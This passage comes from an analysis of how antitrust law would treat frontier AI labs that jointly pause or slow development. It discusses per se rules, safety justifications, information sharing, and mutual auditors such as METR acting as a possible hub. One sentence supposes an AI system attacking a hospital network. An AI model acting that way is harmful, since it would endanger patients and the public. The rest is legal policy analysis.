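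The states accused the asset managers of pressing companies in another industry to cut output. Kernodle called this a new kind of restraint and would not condemn it per se, but he noted that an agreement among competitors to reduce their own industry's output is unlawful per se. Labs that agreed to a pause would be restricting their own work, so they could not rely on the novelty that helped the asset managers.

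Both federal antitrust agencies had filed a statement supporting the states. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied doing anything unlawful. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*, Vanguard also promised that for five years it would neither urge any company to cut its carbon emissions nor participate in organizations that require members to commit to climate goals. A similar settlement could stop an AI developer from joining the organizations that write safety commitments.

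BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case. According to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc.*, they asked the court in March 2026 to throw out claims based on electricity buyers, arguing that these buyers were too far removed from the coal market, and the states opposed the request in April. Morgan Lewis' *Antitrust Scrutiny of ESG Initiatives by State Attorneys General Heats Up* (2025) advised companies to make sure their public environmental messages reflect a unilateral strategy.

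Not every climate case has gone the same way. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired for decades to delay renewable energy, as Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit* reported. The allegations against the asset managers also remain unproven, but the ruling in their case shows how much of a case a plaintiff can build from public pledges, similar timing and a shared cause.

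### A lab pauses alone

Suppose Lab A stops training its next model because its safety tests have gone badly, and announces this without mentioning its competitors. Section 1 does not apply because Lab A has made no agreement. A plaintiff could suspect that others had privately assured Lab A they would follow, and would point out how much money it was giving up. Without evidence of such an assurance, the bad test results are the more natural explanation. Lab A may even hope that its example will shame the others into stopping. That hope is lawful, as is a gas station owner's hope that the other station will follow when he raises his price first.

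This is roughly what Anthropic did in November 2026, and its documents should show why. The risk rises if Lab A's executives call their counterparts before the announcement, even as a courtesy, because a plaintiff could then describe the pause as the first step in a plan.

### A lab says it will pause if the others do

Lab A now announces that it will stop if Labs B and C verifiably stop too. No one has accepted, so there is still no agreement, and Kernodle's distinction between a promise to the public and a promise to a competitor helps Lab A. But the FTC may see the announcement as an invitation to collude because Lab A, like the chief executive of Valassis, has told its rivals what it will do if they hold back and what will happen if they don't.

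Lab A can answer that its statement has a purpose other than coordination, because governments deciding whether to build a system for verifying pauses need to know whether labs would use it. Valassis's analysts, by contrast, had little use for a detailed plan for ending a price war. Lab A is also offering to give up sales to avoid a danger, whereas Valassis wanted higher prices for the same coupons. The FTC could reply that customers lose the better model whatever Lab A's motive, and that motive is a poor test of an offer to reduce output.

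A stated expectation as vague as Anthropic's June pledge is harder for rivals to accept, so it looks less like an offer. A pledge that named Labs B and C, set a ceiling on computing power and proposed a starting date would be more useful for safety but much closer to Valassis's call. An FTC case would probably end in an order not to repeat the statement. Lab A's bigger problem is that its words could be used as evidence of an agreement if the others later stop.

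### A rival answers "we agree"

Lab B's chief executive responds publicly, "We agree." A plaintiff would argue that the two labs now have an offer and an acceptance. Making the deal in public or without a contract would not protect it. Under *Interstate Circuit*, it is enough that Lab B accepted an invitation knowing that it called for joint action. The government could sue before anyone stopped training, because the agreement itself is the violation, but private plaintiffs seeking damages would have to show that it injured them.

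Lab B has a real defense if "we agree" only expressed an opinion, as it often does when people say it about an essay. When Demis Hassabis said "I think so" to a question about a universal pause, he was answering an interviewer, and a court should be slow to treat such a reply as a commitment. Lab A's condition may also require every leading lab to take part, in which case Lab B's acceptance alone would not require anyone to stop. A court could still find that the two labs had agreed on a plan to carry out once a third joined.

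The defense gets weaker as the reply becomes more useful. If Lab B adds that it will stop on the first of the month, or proposes an inspector, it is discussing terms. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire" of a coordinated pause, because commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection make the pause work but also establish that an agreement exists. Lab B would be safer saying that it shares Lab A's concern and will make its own decision, but that would reassure Lab A much less. The 2026 lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact depends partly on how to read replies like these.

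### Every lab stops in the same week

Finally, suppose that no one replies to Lab A, but the leading labs all stop training in the same week, Lab A on Monday, Lab B on Wednesday and Lab C on Friday. They may simply be following each other. Following a rival's pause then looks no worse than following its prices, since *Brooke Group* covers decisions about output as well as price. The innocent explanation would be stronger after a shared shock, such as an AI system attacking a hospital network on Sunday. Each lab would then have an obvious reason to stop, just as each distributor had a reason to turn down the Crest.

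The comparison with prices has two weaknesses. First, training runs are harder to observe than prices, so if the labs were relying on each other's pauses, a plaintiff would ask how each lab knew the others had paused. A system for checking this would be hard to explain without some contact between the labs, even if it ran through an outside auditor. Second, a long pause, unlike a price rise, is hard to reverse, which brings the case closer to the perilous step described in *Musical Instruments*.

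A plaintiff would cite Lab A's conditional promise along with the timing, the small number of labs and any meetings between them. After the BlackRock and shale oil rulings, those allegations would probably survive a motion to dismiss in many courts. But if the documents showed each lab reacting to public news and reaching its own decision, a judge would have good grounds under *Text Messaging* to end the case before trial. A lab that stops should therefore record its reasons at the time and, unlike the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, have the executives who made the decision testify to them.

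## Whether a joint slowdown is an output restriction that safety can justify

Suppose a plaintiff has convinced a court that several frontier developers agreed to slow down. The developers will want to explain that they did it to prevent a disaster. The argument for ignoring that explanation has three steps:

1. An agreement to slow AI development limits output.
2. Courts condemn naked limits on output per se, whatever the reasons for them.
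3. If a court does consider the reasons, safety doesn't count, because it is not a benefit to competition.

Each step is open to objection, but the developers would gain little by defeating only the middle one. The court would then apply the rule of reason, but the developers might have no justification it would accept.

### What a slowdown limits

Hovenkamp (2023) writes that American antitrust case law has been concerned from the start with reduced output and the higher prices that come with it. An AI lab's output is harder to identify than a cement cartel's, because the lab earns its money by running models it has already trained, and a pause in training need not reduce how much those models are used. The developers could therefore argue that they limited only their research and that nobody bought less AI as a result.

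A joint slowdown can harm customers even if the price and the number of subscribers stay the same, because customers also pay for quality. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a model that is worth $25 a month to each of them, and a better one worth $35 would have replaced it in March at the same price. If the labs agree to wait until September, the subscribers together lose $600 million in value. Competition authorities broadly accept that their analysis should include quality, but the OECD reported that few of them had an effective way to include it systematically. A plaintiff would probably persuade a court that a pause limits output, but then struggle to quantify the loss.

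The objection is stronger for small slowdowns. If several labs jointly adopted something like Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research, the effect on customers might be smaller than that of an ordinary release delay.

The number of labs that take part also matters. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about limits on what colleges could offer their athletes, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) gave the example of a group of moving companies with about 6% of its market. If the group did less work, companies with the other 94% would take over that work. A pact that left out strong AI developers would restrict output just as little. A pause that included them would do more for safety, but a court could also more easily treat it as an output restriction.

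### When courts set the per se rule aside

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had agreed through the NCAA, which runs most American college sports, to limit how many football games each could put on television. The Supreme Court described this as a limit on output of the kind that courts ordinarily condemn per se, but it declined to apply the per se rule because colleges have to agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, to have anything to sell. It still ruled against the NCAA after a fairly brief review of its justifications.

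In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979) (*BMI*), thousands of composers had let two organizations sell licenses that covered all their songs for a single fee, so rivals were in effect setting a joint price. The Supreme Court again declined to apply the per se rule. A license for a huge catalogue was a different product from a license for one song, no composer could offer it alone, and composers remained free to license their own songs separately.

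Frontier developers already build and sell models without agreeing on a pace, so they can't claim that a pause makes the product possible. In *Alston*, the Court noted that college games had gone ahead without the restrictions the athletes were challenging. A developer might answer that a pause creates a different product, AI that people have reason to trust. But the blanket license in *BMI* was a new product, while labs that merely paused would keep selling the same models for longer.

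The developers have a better argument, which is that American courts have little experience with rivals who hold back a product because they fear a catastrophe. In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that judges should use the per se rule only after "considerable experience" with a type of restraint, when they can confidently predict that it would fail in almost every case.

Courts have much experience with rivals who agree to produce less. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts knew too little about health care to apply the per se rule. The Supreme Court answered that the rule did not need a new justification for every industry. A plaintiff challenging a joint slowdown would argue that the same is true of AI.

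The per se rule, however, depends on a prediction that judges learned to make from cartels that wanted higher prices. That prediction applies well to a year-long halt in all training, but less well to a pause that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and ends when its developer has fixed the fault. A court would probably condemn the halt per se and might well examine the test-based pause more fully.

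Even when the per se rule does not apply, a court may not require a detailed market analysis. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers, who wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule, but it also did not require the FTC to study the market in detail, because the dentists had withheld something their customers wanted and had no good reason for doing so. A joint pause would similarly withhold the next model from customers who want it.

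Defendants who get a full trial under the rule of reason usually win. In a brief cited in *Alston*, 65 professors counted 897 such cases since 1977 and found that plaintiffs lost 809 of them because they did not show substantial harm to competition. The leading AI labs should not expect the same odds, because many of those plaintiffs were probably suing companies with little market power, whereas a pact among the four or five strongest labs would cover most frontier AI development.

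### Why the engineers lost

The most difficult precedent for the developers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to quote a fee until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would push engineers to do inferior work and so endanger the public. AI developers who defended a pause would argue nearly the same thing about competition on speed.

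The trial judge had struck down the engineering society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether such bidding was dangerous, and the society wanted the courts to consider its evidence. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge, holding that a defendant cannot justify a restraint under the rule of reason by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. It called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy and refused to make an exception for engineers whose projects affect public safety. A court that followed this reasoning would not consider the developers' evidence that racing is dangerous, however strong it was.

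The decision leaves some room for narrower rules. The engineers' ban covered even simple projects and experienced clients, so it went much further than safety required. The Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes regulate and promote competition, and allowed the society to ask for a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. A rule against releasing models that fail a particular safety test would be closer to that guideline than a general agreement to stop racing.

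The developers might argue that their case is different because the danger falls on people who never bought the product. For this reason, Felstead thinks courts may view pauses triggered by monitored tests more favorably. But the engineers' safety argument also concerned outsiders, since most people who cross a bridge did not hire its designer.

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) makes a safety justification even harder to defend. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. They said that better pay would mean better representation for poor defendants, who neither paid the fees nor took part in the bargaining. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the higher fees had improved representation, but still held the boycott illegal per se. Unlike the lawyers, who had an obvious interest in higher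 fees, a lab that pauses gives up revenue. But a joint pause also saves each lab a great deal of money, so the developers could not claim to be disinterested either.

In *Alston*, the colleges asked for special treatment because their rules served higher education. The Court replied that Congress, not the courts, decides when to make exceptions to antitrust law, as it has for farm cooperatives and insurance. Grimes (2021), in *Supreme Court Reaffirms that Social Benefits Cannot Trump Competition*, describes the colleges' loss as the latest in a string of such defeats. Courts are reluctant partly because defendants could raise so many other causes. An expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that accepting one benefit unrelated to competition would open the door to many more. Another pointed to a long history of industries justifying anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

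### Arguments the courts have not closed off

A developer could present safety as something customers value. If one lab's model caused a disaster, buyers and governments might turn against every lab, and the industry would sell much less for years. A short pause could then increase output in the long run, which courts recognize as a benefit. The argument is speculative, because nobody can say how customers would react. It also covers only the dangers that would cost the industry sales, which may be a small part of the total.

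Scholars disagree about what counts as a benefit. Newman, in *Procompetitive Justifications in Antitrust Law*, finds the case law tangled and contradictory, and argues for a "market failure" approach to deciding which justifications courts should accept. Economists count harm to outsiders as a market failure, because the people making a deal have no reason to take it into account. Read broadly, Newman's approach might therefore let courts consider the danger of a catastrophe, but a narrower reading would limit them to failures that hurt buyers, such as their inability to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

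The U.S. Supreme Court also has not settled whether a benefit in one market can make up for harm in another. The parties in *Alston* agreed that it could, so the Court expressed no view, although the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged it not to allow such trades. A ruling that allowed them would help the developers only partly, because people who would die in a pandemic are not customers in another market.

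European rules count benefits to outsiders a little more often. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow benefits to society to count under Article 101(3) if the customers who bear the cost are largely among the people who benefit, and gain enough to offset it. Suppose a slowdown costs customers $30 million and spares the public an expected $100 million of harm. If customers are a tenth of the people at risk, they gain $10 million and the agreement fails the test, but if they are half, they gain $50 million and it passes. As AI tools spread, a safety pause would meet this condition more easily. The UK's competition authority went further in 2023, saying it would count the benefits to all British consumers, but only for agreements that help fight climate change.

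### MIT's partial victory

The best American authority for considering a social justification is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's decision in *U.S. v. Brown University in Providence in State of R.I.* (1993). In 1958 MIT and the eight Ivy League universities began coordinating their financial aid. They agreed to award aid only to students who needed it, which ruled out merit scholarships, and met each April to settle how much the family of each student admitted to more than one of the schools should pay. The Justice Department sued in 1991. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and lost after an abbreviated review.

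The appeals court reversed the decision and sent the case back because the trial judge had not adequately considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications". The court agreed that financial aid was part of the price of a commercial service, but thought the universities' circumstances called for a fuller analysis than the per se rule provides. According to MIT News' *Vest Hopes for Fresh Look at Antitrust Aid Case*, the majority wrote that MIT's nonprofit status and pursuit of social goals recognized by Congress would influence whether it had broken the law. The third judge would have ruled for MIT outright, because he did not think the Sherman Act covered charitable aid.

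This precedent would help AI developers mainly by getting their evidence before a judge. They are not charities, and even Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors may weigh public aims against profit, sells its products for money. The majority also tied the social benefits to competitive ones, suggesting that the universities might be regulating competition in order to enhance it.

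MIT settled later that year, so no court decided whether its justifications were good enough. *Ivy League Price-Fixing* (Austin 2006) calls the arrangement a textbook price cartel that ran for more than thirty years. *Alston* has since weakened *Brown*, because the Supreme Court refused to give colleges special treatment for aims quite similar to MIT's. A court outside the Third Circuit is not bound by *Brown* anyway.

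### A pause that belongs to a testing project

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (7th Cir. 1985), an appliance retailer and a home-improvement retailer had built stores side by side and promised not to sell each other's main products. An agreement that only divided up the products would probably have been illegal per se. But the retailers might not have agreed to share the site if each could use the other's showroom and advertising to win sales of the same goods. The court judged the promise under the rule of reason because it could have helped the joint venture when the retailers made it.

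Developers could try to attach a pause to a project in the same way. Suppose several labs develop a shared set of tests for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, run them on each other's unreleased models, and work together on fixes. That project produces something no lab has by itself. The developers would have to show that the project needed the pause, and whether they could would depend on the kind of pause they had agreed to.

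| What the labs agree to do | How it might help the testing project | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back each model until the shared tests on it are finished | Testers can find a danger before the public has the model | The wait must not outlast the tests |
| Hold back a model that fails until its developer has fixed the fault | The tests have a consequence, so labs take them seriously | Each lab could promise this to the public instead |
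| Hold back similar models when another lab's model fails | A lab can report a failure without losing customers to its rivals | One lab's failure stops another lab's sales |
| Stop all frontier training for a year | Researchers have more time to improve the tests | The testing could go on without it |

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails should stop training it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone understands the danger and safeguards are in place. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* compares several versions of this agreement. If the labs sign a contract with each other, there is a considerable risk that a court will apply the per se rule. If each signs separately with an independent auditor who runs objective tests, the labs have an arguable case for the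 rule of reason, although one company's failed test would still suppress another's output.

The labs' need for such a promise is similar to the retailers' in *Polk Bros.* A lab that reports a failure and stops alone loses customers to rivals whose models may have the same fault. It would then be tempted to choose easy tests or keep quiet about the results, which would make the project much less useful. If the others also stop, a lab loses less by reporting honestly.

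A plaintiff would answer that OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 without a pause. But those models were already public, so there was no release to delay. The plaintiff might also say that the same logic would protect any cartel whose members claimed that competition made it too hard to be honest, which is close to what the engineers said. The developers would need to show that the pause improved the tests, not just that the labs felt safer once they had stopped competing.

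A court should not require a pause to be the least restrictive option imaginable. In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned against making the law depend on fine judgments about necessity, because a skilled lawyer can nearly always think of a less restrictive alternative. The pause would still need to cover only the models and time that the testing required.

This is probably the developers' best defense, because a judge would not have to weigh lives against competition. But it covers little, since no testing project needs a limit as broad as the coordinated pacing that Amodei proposed.

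### The automakers and smog

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete over equipment to reduce air pollution from cars. In 1955 they had agreed to share patents on this equipment without royalties, and they presented that agreement as cooperation on a public health problem. According to the complaint, they also agreed to install new equipment only on a common date, and several times agreed to delay installation. In 1961, for example, they allegedly agreed to wait until the 1963 models to install a device nationwide, though they could have put it on the 1962 models.

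The companies settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree forbade them to agree to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents royalty-free to anyone.

Like the automakers, labs in a safety pause would agree on when to introduce a technology, each knowing that no rival would embarrass it by going first. They would also exchange technical information for a public purpose, which might remind a skeptical prosecutor of what happened under the automakers' patent agreement. But the automakers allegedly delayed devices that made their product safer for bystanders, whereas a pause would delay the product that endangers bystanders. An agreement that no lab would introduce a costly new safeguard before the others would be much closer to the smog case.

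Farmers later sued the automakers over the same conduct because smog had damaged their crops. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit held that they could not recover treble damages, since their losses lay outside the part of the economy that the alleged conspiracy affected. Under American antitrust law, then, people outside the market may be unable to recover for harm that a restraint causes them, and defendants may likewise be unable to justify a restraint by its benefits to those people.

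### The German carmakers

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for colluding with Daimler over cleaner diesel engines. Daimler would have paid about €727 million, but received immunity because it had revealed the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, and shared estimates of how much fluid the cars would use. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to clean their exhaust much better than the law required.

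The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, the European category closest to the per se rule. It had never before condemned a cartel solely for limiting technical development, without any price fixing or market sharing, and it reduced the fines by 20% because the case was new. The decision weakens any argument in Europe that an agreement about research does not limit output. Labs that agreed on a ceiling for their models' capabilities would also be promising not to outdo each other on a feature that customers care about.

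The carmakers' agreement had no public benefit to weigh against the harm to competition, since it left drivers with worse cars and everyone else with dirtier air. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation raised no concerns, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software. Even in a cartel case, the Commission distinguished between solving a technical problem together and agreeing not to compete over the result.

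### The broadcasters' code

The television code of the National Association of Broadcasters limited how much advertising its member stations could show. In prime time, network affiliates could carry no more than nine and a half minutes an hour of commercials and other promotional material. The code also limited the number of interruptions and barred most commercials shorter than a minute from advertising more than one product. Stations joined voluntarily, and the main penalty for a breach was losing the right to display the association's seal.

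The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the limits reduced the supply of advertising time and so raised its price. In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene held that the rule about multiple products was illegal per se. A company that wanted to advertise two small products in one 30-second commercial had to buy more time, so the rule increased demand for advertising time. He left the limits on commercial minutes for trial, but the association suspended its advertising rules and later settled before trial.

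The limits on minutes are the closest of these precedents to a safety pause. Competitors agreed to sell less advertising time to their paying customers and said they did it for people who paid nothing. They also risked only their reputations if they broke the rules, as AI developers do for most of their current promises.

Viewers were part of the television market, because stations sold their attention to advertisers. They could change the channel if they disliked the commercials, so each station had a reason to limit its advertising even without a code. People whom an AI catastrophe might kill have no such influence over a lab unless they are its customers. The argument for a joint limit is therefore stronger for AI than it was for television, but the benefit it relies on is also further from any that an American court has accepted.

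## Information sharing, auditors and verification

During a pause, each lab will want to know that the others have stopped. But exchanging information with rivals is itself a classic facilitating practice, because it helps them detect cheating. A plaintiff suing the labs could therefore use the information they shared as evidence against them.

### Eighty years of cases on sharing data

In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court considered an association of hardwood producers that supplied about a third of American output. Members reported their production, their stocks and every sale, including the price and the buyer's name. The association circulated these details to all members, and its analyst warned them against producing too much. The Court found a conspiracy to raise prices, although the members had made no explicit agreement on prices. It contrasted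 the scheme with a commodity exchange, whose reports go to both buyers and sellers, with no analyst urging them to act in harmony.

Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court approved an information exchange among 22 flooring makers who held about 70% of the market. Their association circulated average costs and summaries of completed sales, but not buyers' names or current prices. It also published its statistics in trade journals that most buyers read.

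In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), a box maker that wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer would ask, and the rival would answer, expecting the same favor in return. The companies did this without an association or regular reports, and together they shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the southeastern United States. The Court ruled against them because the exchanges had stabilized prices in a market with few large sellers and a standard product.

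In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court said that exchanging prices is not per se illegal, rejecting some lawyers' reading of *Container*. It said that the effect of an exchange depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that exchanges of current prices are the most dangerous.

The most useful modern decision is *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), from the Second Circuit. An Exxon employee accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of sharing detailed data on the pay of managers and technical staff, partly through an outside consultant. She did not have to show that the companies had agreed on salaries, because an agreement to exchange information can itself violate Section 1 if it harms competition under the rule of reason. The companies argued that jobs differ too much for rivals to coordinate pay, but the court noted that the companies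 had found a way to match positions with one another. Labs that adopted a common set of tests would likewise make their models easier to compare.

A lawyer advising on an exchange would look at these features of the data:

- Figures on completed sales are safer than current figures, and plans for the future are riskier still.
- Averages across many firms are safer than figures for a named firm.
- Information that customers can also see is safer than information that only rivals receive.
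- Technical findings are usually safer than prices, costs or planned output.

The small number of frontier labs also counts against them, but their products differ and change every few months, so coordinating is harder for them than it was for the box makers.

European law is stricter about brief contacts. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between rivals can be enough to establish a concerted practice. It also presumed that companies that stay in the market use what they learned at the meeting.

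### The safety zone that the agencies withdrew

In health care policy statements from the 1990s, the two US antitrust agencies described price and wage surveys they would not normally challenge. An outside party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which contributed more than 25% of it. Companies in many other industries used these conditions as a guide.

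The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Justice Department officials had argued that modern software can extract useful predictions from data once considered too old or too anonymous to cause harm. The agencies did not set new thresholds. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. It would let RealPage train its models on nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old. The limit would apply only to RealPage, but other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that it is four times the three months in the withdrawn statements.

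By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead reports that several submissions included requests to protect safety work among AI labs.

The old safety zone would hardly have helped with a pause. It required every figure to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than 25%, and the frontier has too few labs for that. If only two labs took part, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's exactly. An average would also not show which lab was still training.

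### What a check on a pause would reveal

To check that rivals are keeping to a pause, a lab needs current information about each named rival's output, which is close to the riskiest kind of information for competitors to exchange under antitrust law. Some of the other information a check might reveal is much less sensitive.

| Information | Period | Detail | Public now? | Subject | Risk if rivals see it |
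|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release dates | Future | One lab | Rarely | Commercial | High |
| Computing power used for training | Current | One lab | No | Technical, but it suggests how large the next model is and when it will arrive | High |
| Danger tests on an unreleased model | Current | One lab | No | Technical, but it hints at how good the model is | Moderate |
| Danger tests on a released model | Past | One lab | Often | Technical | Low |
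| Safety incidents | Past | Can omit the lab's name | Sometimes | Technical | Low |

The companies regard the riskier items as secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that sharing projected release dates or pricing plans could weaken competition even without a formal agreement. It adds that a lab given access to a rival's unreleased model might infer market-sensitive facts from it.

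Rivals would not need to see any of these figures, though, if an evaluator told them whether each lab was keeping to the limit.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

The scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 starts from test results and needs no fixed date for a pause. As *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
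2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure, stop work on similar models and also withhold related research.
4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only after meeting set safety thresholds.

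Rivals share information at the third step, where a notice saying only that a model failed would not be enough. To know which of its own models are similar to the failed one, a lab would have to learn something about that model, such as its size or how its developer trained it. A neutral auditor could solve this by comparing the models and telling each lab only whether it has to stop. The labs would then learn less about each other, but the auditor would have much more control over what the labs produce.

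Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What commits the labs | How they learn of a failure | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Only public pressure | From the lab or its evaluator | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | The lab that failed must tell the others | Considerable risk of per se condemnation |
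| Mutual auditor | Each lab's own contract with the same auditor | The auditor tells them | An arguable case for the rule of reason, but one lab's failure still limits another's output |
| Legal duty | A statute or regulation | As the law provides | No violation when labs pause because the law requires it |

Felstead's view of voluntary pausing depends on the labs not having agreed to pause, but they could still have an agreement to exchange information. If each routinely told the others about failed tests and expected the same in return, they would be doing roughly what the box makers did, though with technical results instead of prices. A lab that publishes its failures avoids most of this problem.

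### Whether an auditor could become a hub

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, rivals (the spokes) coordinate through a company that deals with each of them separately (the hub). Courts look for a rim, which is an understanding among the rivals themselves. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts, which courts judge more leniently. *Interstate Circuit* is an early example of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the cinema chains as the hub and the film distributors as the spokes.

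*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (7th Cir. 2000) is closer to a conditional pledge. Toys "R" Us, then a dominant American toy retailer, was losing customers to warehouse clubs such as Costco. It persuaded Mattel, Hasbro and other manufacturers to keep many of their popular toys out of the clubs. The manufacturers did not want to give up those sales unless their competitors did too, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves.

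The mutual auditor could be treated as the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, as Toys "R" Us was. Each lab signs only with the auditor, but it promises to stop when the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed, and it would probably refuse to sign unless its rivals did. A plaintiff would call those linked promises the rim, meaning the agreement among the labs themselves. The labs could answer that the auditor applies objective tests and has nothing to sell, whereas Toys "R" Us was protecting its own sales. That would help them argue for the rule of reason, but it would not disprove the agreement.

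An auditor could also become a hub just by passing information between labs. In *Todd*, using an outside consultant did not protect the oil companies' information exchange. An auditor that knowingly joined an unlawful scheme would be jointly liable for the full trebled damages, which could bankrupt a nonprofit. Auditors therefore have their own reasons to keep the labs' promises separate.

### The evaluators already inside the labs

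METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is the closest to a common auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2026) said it wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence the public report disclosed, but had no editorial control.

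In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact material in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic had more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it made no redactions.

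In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will therefore work with OpenAI and Anthropic, two close rivals, at once. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted version. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access, which Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

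Neither company has announced that it will pause when an evaluator reports on the other, so these arrangements have no obvious rim connecting the two. The risk from information sharing is also fairly low, mainly because the companies want to keep their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

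When a developer controls what evaluators can publish, it is harder for evaluators to prove anything to a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If OpenAI relied on such a report to confirm that Anthropic had paused, it would have to trust METR's judgment, and Anthropic would have chosen which evidence OpenAI saw.

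Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not an adequate check because it has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. A plaintiff would cite the same ties as a possible channel for information between the labs.

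METR's published findings were still informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Legislators and customers can use this recent, company-specific figure, but so can a rival deciding how fast to develop its own models.

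### Designs that lower the risk

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Whoever writes those standards could reduce the antitrust risk considerably without making verification useless.

The most valuable change would be for evaluators to report compliance quickly and release the evidence slowly or not at all. If the commitment capped computing power per training run, for example, the evaluator could announce each month whether a lab had stayed under the cap. In the two-lab example, an impatient lab would cheat if its rival took two quarters to respond, so 12-month-old data would come too late to deter it. A prompt yes or no would be enough to deter cheating, provided the rivals trusted the evaluator.

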